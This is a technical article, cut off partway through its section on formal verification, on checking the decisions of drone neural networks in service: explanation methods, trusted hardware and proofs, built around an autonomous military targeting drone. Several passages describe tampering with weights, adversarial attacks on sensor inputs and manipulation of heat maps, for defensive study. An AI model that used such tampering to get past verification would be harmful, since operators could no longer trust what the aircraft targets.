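# Verifying the AI decisions of unmanned aircraft in service: explanation methods, trusted execution environments and formal verification

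## What does it mean to keep checking an unmanned aircraft's AI decisions?

An unmanned aircraft, or drone, flies without a pilot on board. Until recently, a person on the ground made nearly all the decisions. In December 2022, Gupta, Bayen and colleagues wrote in *Emerging Technology and Policy Co-Design Considerations for the Safe and Transparent Use* that human operators manage every aspect of small drones' operations, apart from conveniences such as automatic landing and return to base. On some aircraft, onboard neural networks now detect objects in camera images, steer around obstacles or choose what the aircraft does next, sometimes without anyone approving the result before the aircraft acts on it.

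Engineers usually test such a network before release. Continuous verification means checking its decisions, or the evidence for them, throughout service. Whether an aircraft can do this on its own hardware depends on the hardware and on what "checking" means, because people use the word for several tasks.

### Two computers and one neural network

Drones of this kind usually carry two computers. The flight controller is a small real-time computer that stabilises the aircraft and drives its motors and control surfaces. The mission computer runs the neural networks and sends the flight controller high-level commands. PX4's *Companion Computers*, a documentation page for an open-source autopilot, describes a layout in which the mission computer usually runs Linux and connects to the flight controller by serial or Ethernet cable. Traffic to and from the ground usually passes through the mission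 computer, so whoever controls that machine can alter what the ground receives.

Technology Innovation Institute's *As Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Get Smarter, Can You Trust the Flight Controller?* explains that the split lets engineers update or replace fast-changing AI software without touching the code that keeps the aircraft in the air. The Abu Dhabi institute is promoting its own flight controller in the piece, but the argument is standard. The split protects only the aircraft's stability, so a stable aircraft can still fly to the wrong place.

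The example throughout is a real drone system that the Swedish company Scaleout tested at Karlskoga, in snow and fog at −18 °C, and described in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). The drone searched for three kinds of military vehicle (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle) and pursued its chosen target with no operator in the loop and no outside computer. Its mission computer was an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a module smaller than a playing card, and its detector was YOLOv8 Nano, a small network that finds and labels objects in images. The performance figures are the company's own. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* treats this flight as separate from BAE Systems' Winter Demo 2026, in which a munition using Scaleout's software struck an armoured engineering vehicle.

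The camera delivers about 30 frames a second. For each object in a frame, the detector outputs a class, a box around the object, a confidence score and a timestamp. Ordinary code handles the remaining steps. It estimates the vehicle's position from the size of the box and the known size of that type of vehicle, then averages successive estimates, giving more weight to confident detections. A scoring formula ranks the targets, and a PID controller, a standard feedback loop that corrects steering errors, steers the drone toward the highest-ranked one. If the target disappears, the drone flies to its last known position and resumes the pursuit once a new detection passes a confidence threshold.

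The detector is the only part of the chain that Scaleout describes as a neural network, and every later step depends on its output. If the detector labels a lorry as a radar vehicle with high confidence, the scoring formula can put the lorry at the top of the list even when the formula works as intended. Other aircraft use neural networks at other stages. A collision-avoidance network selects a manoeuvre based on another aircraft's relative position and speed, and a language model can choose among mission actions from a written description of the situation.

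A check on an aircraft's decisions has little time to run. Scaleout set a target of 30 ms or less from image to result, because errors in estimated position grow with both speed and delay, and it reports sustaining about 30 ms in the field. At roughly 20 m/s, the aircraft travels 0.6 m in that time. A new frame arrives every 33 ms, so if the detector keeps the processor busy for 30 ms, a check that has to share the processor and finish before the next frame gets about 3 ms. If a check takes one second, the aircraft flies 20 m and about 30 new frames arrive before it finishes, which is too late to stop the decision it was checking, though it could still stop a later one.

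### What the network computes

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, adds a list of offsets *b* and applies an activation function σ to each result:

*y* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

Training sets the weights and offsets, while the activation function is a fixed non-linear function. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, while tanh and sigmoid follow S-shaped curves. Without the activation function, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single multiplication and addition, and the network could represent only straight-line relationships. This non-linearity also makes it hard to prove anything about the network as a whole.

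### Three questions under one word

Suppose the Swedish drone's detector reports a radar vehicle with a confidence of 0.9. Someone who wants to "verify" that report could be asking any of these:

1. Did the approved network compute this output from the real sensor data?
2. Is the output acceptable?
3. Why did the network produce it?

The question about the approved network is where a decision came from. An intruder might have swapped the file of weights or fed the detector a recorded image instead of the live camera feed. A trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses part of this problem. It is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose code and data the main operating system cannot read or change, and the hardware can sign a statement of which code it has loaded there (attestation). A cryptographic proof of inference addresses the same problem with mathematics instead of trusted hardware.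 Even if either method works perfectly, the detector could still be wrong about whether there is a radar vehicle in the picture. Protecting the computation also does not by itself protect the cable from the camera.

A specification sets the standard for judging whether a system's outputs are acceptable. It states precisely which outputs are allowed for a given set of inputs. For a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of allowed outputs *Y*, it requires that *f*(*x*) lies in *Y* for every *x* in *X*. For example, a specification might require the detector's label to stay the same if every pixel of a given image changes by no more than two brightness levels. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the system meets the specification for every input in the set, whereas testing tries only some of those inputs.

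Model checking is a form of formal verification for systems that move from state to state. A program explores all reachable states of a formal model, which here means a mathematical description of the system and not a trained network, and looks for a state in which a property fails. The Swedish drone's switching logic is well suited to this method. One property to check could be "the drone never starts steering at a target without a detection above the threshold". Model checking can need a lot of memory because the number of possible states grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 possible states, and forty give about a trillion.

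Proving that an AI decision is acceptable is difficult because nobody knows how to write "this is a radar vehicle" as a condition on pixels. People can specify that the label should be stable or that the aircraft should stay inside a boundary, which are useful substitutes for correctness. Runtime monitors, which check behaviour against stated rules while the system runs, also depend on those rules being right.

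An explanation method shows which inputs or features influenced a network's output, often as a heat map laid over the image. An engineer might learn from one that the detector was responding to tracks in the snow and hardly at all to the vehicle. But a heat map can look sensible even when the label is wrong or somebody has tampered with the network.

Whether a drone is running its approved network and whether its decisions are correct are separate questions. The approved network can mislabel a lorry in fog, and a tampered network can label every frame correctly except those the attacker wants it to get wrong. Calling a drone "verified" therefore means little unless the claim specifies which question was answered.

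### Why approval before release does not settle it

The most ordinary reason to keep checking an unmanned aircraft's AI decisions is that its network changes. Scaleout's platform can push new models to single drones or whole swarms without manual work. Ground stations train on data from their own units and share only the resulting changes to the model, which the platform merges and sends back out. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026) also offers continuous training on the devices in the field, with a record of every model version and the hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its software package. The record identifies the package behind each version, but it cannot by itself show which network a particular aircraft was running at a particular moment. Training can also continue without a connection. In a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, according to Tom's Hardware, a laboratory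 node kept learning after its connection was cut and sent its updates when the link returned.

A network may change before it is installed on an aircraft, even if nobody retrains it. Engineers often convert its weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones to save memory and time. Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems*, cite earlier findings that this conversion sharply weakens the effect of adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately misleading inputs so that it learns to resist them. Evidence of that resistance in the 32-bit version therefore does not establish it in the 8-bit version that flies.

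Detectors can also become less accurate when conditions change. In the same paper, Savva and colleagues tested a camera-only detector from the YOLO family on images taken from drones. Its mean average precision, a standard score for how well a detector finds and labels objects, fell from 39.87% to 16.23% when they added random noise to the images. Adding an infrared camera raised the scores to 53.31% without noise and 20.89% with it. Random noise only roughly imitates a failing sensor, but Scaleout reports that heavy fog challenged its own detectors in Sweden. It also expects camouflage and new types of target to make a model that isn't updated less accurate over time.

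All of this can happen without an enemy. An enemy adds other dangers, of which Technology Innovation Institute singles out altered firmware, unauthorised updates and stolen cryptographic keys. An attacker might get in through the radio link. Gupta and colleagues found in 2022 that drones' wireless traffic might be entirely unprotected and that American rules did not require encryption. Capture is worse, and a drone built to fly over hostile ground will sometimes come down there. Its finders then have the board, the weights and as much time as they like to examine them. A check designed to catch computer faults may be useless against someone who has the hardware. If the finders extract a key that other aircraft trust, forged messages can pass as genuine.

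### What the aircraft can carry

The mission computer has little spare capacity for extra work. NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin* lists the 8 GB version of the Orin Nano at 7 to 25 W, with a memory bandwidth of 102 GB/s. That allows about 3 GB to be read in 30 ms, so a check that has to read more than that cannot finish within the time budget, however fast the arithmetic. The operating system, the camera software and the detector also use the same memory. The largest developer kit in the family has 64 GB and twice the bandwidth, but it draws up to 60 W and measures 11 cm square by 7 cm high.

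Moving the check to the flight controller, which has the better claim to trust, does not help because it could not store the network whose output it would be checking. The Pixhawk 6X, a current model, has 1 MB of working memory and 2 MB of storage, according to Holybro's *Technical Specification*, while YOLOv8 Nano takes up about 10.7 MB, according to its publisher, Ultralytics.

A computer that uses more power also tends to weigh more, because it needs a larger heatsink. Holybro's *Dimension & Weight* lists a carrier board with a Jetson, a heatsink and a flight controller at 185 g without its case, including 65 g for the heatsink and 25 g for the Jetson module. Another board, described in ArduPilot's *ARK Jetson PAB Carrier Overview*, weighs 166 g and needs a supply of at least 4 A at 5 V, or 20 W. On an electric aircraft, that power comes from the same battery that drives the motors.

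A ground station can hardly do the checking over a basic telemetry radio, because the link is too slow. ArduPilot's *SiK Radio* gives a default rate of 64 kbit/s, which reaches a little over a kilometre with small antennas, and a maximum of 250 kbit/s, with range falling as the rate rises. At the default rate, sending one copy of YOLOv8 Nano takes at least 22 minutes, and sending an uncompressed colour image of 640 by 640 pixels takes two and a half minutes. Compression helps a great deal and video radios are much faster, but the Swedish drone's designers assumed that there might be no link at all. Their system stores its detections and sends them when it can. That suits an investigation after the flight, but a check meant to stop a bad decision has to run on board.

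### What happened when researchers tried small decision models on a board

Networks that choose mission actions are larger than the tiny Swedish detector. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (November 2026), Michelson, Muric and colleagues give an unusually frank account of trying to run some. UAVBench is a set of multiple-choice questions, each describing a drone's situation in text and offering seven possible actions. In one, a search-and-rescue drone near an airport faces a strengthening crosswind, poor satellite positioning and a 30% battery reserve. The answer marked correct is to drop to 60 m and adjust the search grid.

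H2O Lightning 4B, the best of 24 configurations tested on a Mac, answered 77.65% of 2,000 questions correctly. It is a structured decision model, which returns a probability for each option and writes no text. The best text-writing model scored 70.20%, and always answering "C" would have scored 25.30%. The questions were written descriptions with the facts supplied. The scores do not show how a model handles faulty sensors or whether the answers marked correct would be safe in the air.

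The researchers then tried to move four structured decision models to a Qualcomm RB3 Gen 2 board with about 5.25 GiB of usable memory. Three of them never ran there. The board's software could not compile one, and the conversion tool lacked a mathematical operation that another needed. Conversion changed the third model's probabilities slightly, but by more than the tolerance the team had set in advance, so they did not run it. The fourth, H2O, ran partly on the slower main processor because it contained a block of about 497 MiB and the board would not allocate more than 256 MiB of graphics memory in one piece. Some of these failures may come from Qualcomm's software and might not occur on a Jetson, which the team lists as a next step.

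H2O took a median of 16.8 seconds per question on the board, in which time the Swedish drone would fly about 335 m. Two text-writing models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and LFM2 2.6B, took about 4.0 and 6.3 seconds on the same board, equivalent to about 80 and 127 m of flight. These delays might be acceptable for an occasional decision about whether to head home, depending on what the aircraft does while it waits. The team published no energy figures because they had not validated the board's power readings.

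The finding that most complicates verification is that the two text-writing models answered some questions differently on the Mac and on the board, even though Michelson and colleagues used the same model files and prompts on both. LFM2's overall accuracy fell only from 69.30% to 68.30%, but its answers changed on 224 of 1,999 questions, about one in nine. Qwen2.5's answers changed on 56. When the team repeated a sample of the changed questions, every disagreement recurred every time, so the variation was not random. Small differences in rounding are the likely cause, though the team did not trace them. H2O chose the same option on both machines for 97 of 100 questions, but one of its probabilities shifted by as much as 0.17, enough to move an option across a threshold for action.

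A test report from a desktop computer therefore describes the desktop's answers, which may differ from the aircraft's. An investigator auditing a flight could run the approved file on the aircraft's logged inputs and compare the results, but with LFM2 on these two machines, about one answer in nine would fail to match even without tampering. To avoid false alarms, the investigator would need either the same hardware and software as the aircraft or a tolerance for mismatches, and tampering that stayed within that tolerance could go undetected.

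## Can explanation methods check a decision while the aircraft is flying?

An investigator who reruns a logged flight can see whether the outputs match, but matching outputs do not show why the network took a shape in the snow for a radar vehicle. Explanation methods are meant to show why, usually by scoring each part of the input for its influence on the output. Only some of these methods are fast enough to use in flight. The more serious problem is that there is no agreed rule for which scores should stop a decision.

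### Rerunning the network on altered images

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the network's weights. To explain one label on one camera image, a program does the following:

1. It divides the image into patches, say 50.
2. It makes many copies of the image and hides a random selection of patches in each.
3. It runs the network on every copy and records the confidence in the label.
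4. It fits a linear formula that predicts the confidence from which patches are visible, with more weight on copies that closely resemble the original.

The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. A large coefficient for the patch with the tracks means hiding the tracks lowers the confidence a lot. LIME assumes that the network behaves almost linearly close to this one image, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain in *When to Trust AI* (2023), so the formula may be useless for the next image. A detector returns several boxes instead of one label, so SODEx, a variant described in *G-CAME* (2023), scores each patch by its effect on one chosen box.

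KernelSHAP follows the same steps but weights the copies differently, so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are features of the input and the winnings are the network's output. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

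where *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in the set *S* are present, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change that feature *i* makes when it joins *S*. The first bracket makes the sum an average over every order in which the features could join.

Suppose the detector's confidence in "radar vehicle" is 0.1 with both the vehicle and its tracks hidden, 0.5 with only the vehicle visible, 0.6 with only the tracks visible and 0.9 with both visible. The vehicle adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.3 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The Shapley value of the tracks is 0.45. The two values add up to the rise of 0.8 and show that the detector relies more on the tracks than on the vehicle.

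Calculating exact Shapley values for two features takes four runs of the network, and each further feature doubles the number. Twenty patches take about a million runs, or almost nine hours at 30 ms each. Faster exact methods exist for linear models and some decision trees. For neural networks in general, the exact calculation is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, which has no known efficient method. KernelSHAP therefore approximates the values by sampling only some of the feature sets.

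Both methods also require someone to choose whether to fill the hidden patches with black, grey, blur or noise, because a network cannot process an image with missing pixels.

### Using the network's gradients

A gradient measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. Software can calculate the gradients for all the pixels in a single backward run through the network, which takes much less computation than hiding patches one set at a time. But a gradient only describes how the output changes near the current input. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Aouf and Song, 2020) illustrates the problem with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based explanation attributes none of the rise to *x*, even though *x*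 caused all of it.

Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image, to the real input *x*:

IG*ᵢ*(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at separate points along the path, typically about 50 according to He and colleagues.

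Grad-CAM starts from the network's last feature maps, which are coarse grids that show where in the image a learned pattern occurs. It calculates the gradient of the label's score with respect to each map *Aₖ* and averages it over the grid to get a weight *wₖ*. The heat map is ReLU(Σ *wₖAₖ*), enlarged to the size of the image. This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

Grad-CAM was designed for classifiers, which give one answer per image. On a detector, it highlights every object of the chosen class, as *ODAM* (2023) points out. If two radar vehicles are in view, the map may highlight both, which doesn't explain why the drone went after the one on the left. *ODAM* avoids this by calculating gradients for a single detection.

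### From 600 metres to two

If LIME or KernelSHAP uses 1,000 altered copies and the mission computer needs 30 ms for each, running them one after another takes 30 s, in which time the Swedish drone would fly 600 m. The 30 ms is realistic for this hardware: *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports 31.2 ms for a similar small detector on a Jetson Orin Nano, processing one image at a time. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) measured longer times for D-RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighted by how well each detection survives. With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 s per image for YOLOv3 and 170 s for a larger detector, on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre processor that no small drone could carry.

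Batching shortens the wait because the processor reads the weights once for many copies and spends less time fetching data. Holding all 1,000 copies of a 640 by 640 colour image in 32-bit numbers would take 4.9 GB of memory before the network had calculated anything, so an 8 GB board would have to use smaller batches. Even a tenfold speedup, which is optimistic for a board that the detector already keeps busy, would leave a wait of 3 s, in which the aircraft would fly 60 m. Cutting the copies to 100 as well would reduce this to 0.3 s and 6 m, but the scores would be noisier.

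The gradient methods change the sum much more. The estimates below use the common rule of thumb that a full backward run takes twice as long as a forward one.

| Method | Work for one image | Time | Flight at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME or KernelSHAP, one copy at a time | 1,000 forward runs | 30 s | 600 m |
| LIME or KernelSHAP, ten times faster in batches | 1,000 forward runs | 3 s | 60 m |
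| Integrated gradients | 50 forward and backward runs | 4.5 s | 90 m |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward run and part of a backward run | under 0.09 s | under 1.8 m |

Spacing the points on the path unevenly can make integrated gradients up to 3.6 times faster on a graphics processor, according to *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023). That would cut the distance to about 25 m. Special hardware could also help. *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Pan and Mishra, 2023) reports explanations 39 times faster on average than on earlier accelerators, but these ran on a tensor processing unit, a chip that a Jetson does not have.

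The closest thing to a live test with the right kind of detector comes from augmented reality. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) ran LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, on YOLOv8 and YOLOv12 and produced four heat maps a second. LayerCAM ran in parallel with the detector, so it did not delay the display. At that rate, a drone flying at 20 m/s would travel about 5 m before each map was ready, and only about one frame in eight would get a map. No method of this kind fits into the 3 ms that the detector leaves free between frames. But a drone could compute maps for only the frames that matter, such as the one in which it picks a new target, and a map that arrives a quarter of a second later might still be in time to break off a pursuit.

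Engineers often export a detector to TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained networks quickly, which only runs them forward. Grad-CAM also needs a backward pass, so it requires a second copy of the network in other software. That copy takes up memory on a board with little to spare, and its outputs may differ slightly from those of the copy used for the mission. Michelson and colleagues found such differences when they moved language models between machines.

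### Explanations on drones so far

No one seems to have published timings for an explanation method running on a drone's own computer in flight. The closest work is a study by He and colleagues, who trained a network to steer a quadcopter around obstacles using depth images, in which each pixel records a distance. They flew the quadcopter around a tree with a Jetson Nano on board. Their explanation method weights the network's last feature maps as Grad-CAM does, but uses approximate Shapley values instead of gradients. In simulation, it produced a heat map and a short text for each step. In one example, the text was "slow down, climb and turn right" and the heat map highlighted the edge of a rock. They describe the explanations as fast enough for real time, but the speed they measured on the Jetson, up to 60 decisions a second, is for the controller alone.

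*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) reports how long explanations took for a simulated quadcopter, using an unnamed computer. Choosing an action took about 0.05 s. Explaining it took 13.3 s according to the paper's table and about 21 s according to its text, because the network read five depth images at a time and each of their 163,840 pixels needed a Shapley value. Explaining the same decision in terms of a hidden layer with only 48 values took 0.019 s, about 700 times less than the figure in the table.

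The shortcut makes the scores harder for a person to interpret. Someone looking at the image can make sense of a score for a pixel, but a score for the seventeenth value in a hidden layer means very little. Hickling and colleagues fed the scores to a second network, so they did not need a person to read them. That network's results bear on whether an explanation can serve as a check at all.

### Does a heat map describe the network?

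A saliency map cannot check a decision if it would look the same whatever the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. A map that hardly changes as the weights are replaced cannot be describing what the network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so there was nothing meaningful to learn.

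Several popular methods failed. One of them multiplies the gradient by the input, and the outline of a bird stayed visible in its maps throughout the randomisation, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). A network trained on shuffled labels, which could do no better than guess, still yielded sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. These were the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which are both fast. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failures to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without a trained network. If an intruder swapped the weights of a drone's network, a method that fails these tests could go on producing the same reassuring picture of a vehicle.

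The 2018 tests show only whether a map depends on the network. It is harder to establish whether the map identifies the right pixels. The usual test, Deletion, removes pixels in the map's order of importance and records how fast the network's confidence falls. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran Deletion on more than 15 explanation methods with a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 images and 11 ways of filling the removed pixels. The ranking of the methods changed depending on how the removed pixels were filled.

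They show that this happens even with a linear model. For example, suppose the output is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, with *x*₁ = 0.1 and *x*₂ = 0.9. Setting the first pixel to black lowers the output by 0.3, and setting the second to black lowers it by 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. But adding the same amount of noise to each pixel changes the output three times as much for the first pixel as for the second. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. A companion test, Insertion, starts from a filled image and adds the important pixels back. Its rankings were steadier, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score came from images far outside the classifier's training data.

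Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove a more general version of this. They show that any two of three common criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when only the highlighted features are kept. Comprehensiveness measures the loss when those features are removed, so a large loss is a good sign for this criterion but a bad one for sufficiency. Infidelity measures how well the explanation's scores predict the change in output when the input changes.

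Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose the full image gives a confidence of 0.9, and one explanation highlights the vehicle's body while another highlights its mast. The body alone gives 0.7 and the mast alone 0.4, so the body explanation scores better on sufficiency. Removing the body leaves 0.8, because the mast and tracks together still produce high confidence, while removing the mast leaves 0.7, so the mast explanation scores better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that whoever uses an explanation has to state what it is meant to show about the network and justify the test on that basis, not that faithfulness is meaningless. Nobody seems to have done this for a drone.

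There is little evidence on how well explanation methods work on the detectors that drones use, and it is not encouraging. *A Comparative Study of YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 Performance in Underwater Vision Tasks* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM made a YOLOv8 network trained on a quarter of the data look better than one trained on all of it, contradicting the ordinary accuracy scores. The researchers blame Grad-CAM, which is plausible, although a detector can also become more accurate by relying more on the background. An enemy could also manipulate the explanations. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, cites earlier findings that invisibly small changes to an image can alter its heat map.

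### An explanation has no pass mark

Even if the drone had a perfectly faithful heat map 90 ms after each frame, its software would still need a rule for what to do with it.

Such a rule could make the drone break off if less than half of the heat lies inside the box around the target. This would catch a detector that responds mainly to tracks in the snow. It would miss a lorry that the detector labels as a radar vehicle because of the lorry's own shape, since all the heat would then be on the lorry. It would also raise false alarms whenever the surroundings are legitimate evidence, as a road is for a vehicle. The rule would do the checking, with the explanation as an input like any other sensor reading, and someone would have to show that the threshold separates good decisions from bad ones.

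Hickling and colleagues trained a second network, instead of writing a rule, to judge whether someone was tampering with the depth images. The network read the 48 scores over ten successive steps, was right about 90% of the time and needed a thousandth of a second. The simulated drone completed 97% of its courses in normal flight and 35% under attack, but this comparison overstates the damage. The 97% includes the effect of a hand-written rule that pushed the drone away from obstacles, which the team switched off for the attacks. Without that rule, the drone completed 80% of its courses in normal flight.

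This is the strongest case for using explanations as an in-flight check, because it gives a yes-or-no answer in time. But 90% accuracy is low for a check that runs at every step. If the errors fell evenly on normal and attacked steps, one normal step in ten would raise a false alarm. At the speeds the team measured, that is more than one false alarm a second, and the team's procedure stops the drone at each one. The second network is as opaque as the first and was trained on only one family of attacks. It detects only tampering, so it could miss an ordinary mistake on a genuine image.

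### Explanations that come with a proof

Formal explanations do have a definite result. A program looks for a set of features that is enough to fix the output, rather than scoring each feature. For an input *x*, a set *S* qualifies if every permitted input that agrees with *x* on *S* gets the same label as *x*. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call these methods abduction-based and distinguish them from heuristic ones. Anchors, a successor to LIME, looks for similar rules but only samples the possible variations, so it can show only that the label nearly always holds.

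To find such a set, the program starts with every patch of the image fixed. It frees one patch and uses a verifier to check whether any permitted content of that patch could change the label. If not, the patch stays free; otherwise, the program fixes it again before moving to the next one. The patches still fixed at the end form a set from which none can be removed without losing the guarantee.

Each of those questions is a separate formal verification problem, and an image cut into 400 patches requires 400 of them. At one second each, that takes nearly seven minutes, or 8 km of flight, and verifiers often need far longer than a second for a network the size of a detector. The resulting set may not be the smallest, either. Optimal robust explanations, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe, minimise a stated measure such as the number of features, but finding them takes even more searching.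 This method runs a prover many times where LIME runs the network, and batching on a small board cannot make up for the extra time.

The proof can show which pixels guarantee a label, but it does not show that the label is correct. For example, it might establish that the pixels of one mudguard guarantee the label "radar vehicle" whatever the rest of the picture contains. That result would be certain but alarming, because a mudguard alone should not be enough to identify a radar vehicle.

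### Controllers that people can read

Since explaining a network is so awkward, one alternative is to fly a model that needs no separate explanation, such as a decision tree. Each of the tree's decisions is a chain of comparisons, such as "obstacle closer than 5 m" and then "bearing to the left", that ends in an action. Engineers can distil a tree from a network by recording what the network does in many situations and training the tree to imitate it. A tree with ten levels has at most 1,023 comparisons and 1,024 outcomes. At 16 bytes each, they would take up about 33 kB, so the tree would fit in the 1 MB of a Pixhawk flight controller, which is too small for the detector.

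If the network controls the aircraft and the tree only explains the network's decisions, the explanation is wrong whenever the two disagree. At 30 decisions a second, 98% agreement means a false explanation about every 1.7 s. If the tree controls the aircraft, the explanation is exact, but any skill lost in copying the network into the tree makes the aircraft fly less well.

Fuzzy trees are a more flexible version of decision trees. A fuzzy rule rates how near a wall is on a scale from 0 to 1 and blends the responses. Research Outreach's *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022), a feature produced with the researchers' approval, describes a controller that Timothy Arnett and colleagues at Thales Avionics built this way. Their simulated drone had to stay inside a corridor, using five distance sensors. The team wrote four specifications, one of which required the drone to turn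 away from any wall within 50 m of its side, and checked the controller against them with formal methods. The controller violated several of them, even though people could read its rules. But the formal check allowed the team to find these errors and establish which violations never occur, which a heat map cannot do.

Older navigation software, which builds a map, plans a path and follows it, is also readable. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as highly interpretable but poor at adapting to changing surroundings. They can also be slow. On the same Jetson Nano, He and colleagues got at most 10 decisions a second from the PX4 project's conventional obstacle avoidance, compared with 60 from their network.

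All these substitutes work on a few meaningful numbers, such as distances, bearings and speeds. A 640 by 640 colour image has 1.2 million numbers, none of which means anything alone, and a tree that compared them one by one would be neither accurate nor readable. On the Swedish drone, everything after the detector is already readable code, so only the detector needs explaining, and a tree cannot replace it.

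### Explaining after the landing

The other option is to compute the explanations after the drone returns. KernelSHAP can then take 30 s per frame, and a desktop computer can use ten times as many altered copies of each frame, which makes the scores steadier.

The slow radio link again limits sending frames to the ground for explanation during the flight, even with compression. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) reports that sending one small compressed image at about 100 kbit/s took about 8 s. Remote language models added about 2 s, and the researchers moved everything on board. An aircraft flying at 20 m/s would travel about 200 m during that 10 s delay.

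Explanation methods are best at showing engineers tendencies they did not know the network had, and recordings suit this purpose. Using 2,858 steps pooled from 20 simulated flights, He and colleagues could see which inputs drove each command, and found that their controller turned slightly to the right with no obstacle in view. Hickling and colleagues noticed that the Shapley values fell short of the actual turn by the same amount at every step, which revealed a constant pull to the left in their controller. A single heat map during the flight would probably not have revealed either tendency.

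Rerunning the network after a flight to explain a decision requires a good enough recording of its input. Uncompressed colour frames of 640 by 640 pixels at 30 a second fill about 130 GB an hour. Compression greatly reduces this but alters pixels, so the network may give a different answer from the one under investigation. A drone could keep exact copies of only the frames on which it chose or changed a target, along with the network version and its output. The investigator could then confirm that the rerun reproduces the recorded output before trying to explain it. If the drone does not return, only the frames it transmitted will be available.

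## What can formal verification prove about an aircraft's neural network?

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tried, whereas rerunning a logged flight covers only inputs that the network has already received. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, looks for an input in the set *X* whose output falls outside the allowed set *Y*. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on this counterexample to confirm the fault. If it proves that no such input exists, the specification holds. If it runs out of time or memory first, it remains unknown whether the specification holds.

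Testing every possible input one by one is infeasible. A 640 by 640 colour image contains about 1.2 million numbers. If each number may move up or down by as much as two brightness levels, it has five possible values, so a single photograph has 5 to the power of about 1.2 million nearly identical versions.

### Bounding the output

Verifiers therefore work on whole ranges of inputs at once. Take a made-up network with one input *x*, the drone's sideways drift from its path on a scale from −1 to 1, and one output *y*, a turn command:

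*y* = ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

The specification is that *y* never exceeds 0.6. It holds because the true maximum is 0.5, at *x* = 0.5, but the verifier has to prove that *y* stays within the limit without trying every *x*.

The crudest method is to compute a range for each neuron's output. The first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so *y* is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is above 0.6, so it doesn't prove the property. It is too high because it combines the first neuron's value at *x* = 1 with the second's value of 0, which occurs only when *x* is 0.5 or less.

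Straight-line bounds are tighter because they keep track of *x*. If a ReLU's input *z* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, then

α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line for the first neuron is (*x* + 1)/2. With a slope of 0.25, the lower line for the second is 0.25(*x* − 0.5). Putting both into the formula gives *y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 − 0.5(*x* − 0.5) = 0.75. No other slope does better, and 0.75 is still too high. In a deeper network, the program carries such lines through one layer after another, which is called bound propagation.

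When the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how a leading verifier combines bound propagation with this splitting, known as branch and bound. In outline, such a program does the following:

1. It takes a region from a list, which at first holds only the whole set *X*, and bounds the output there.
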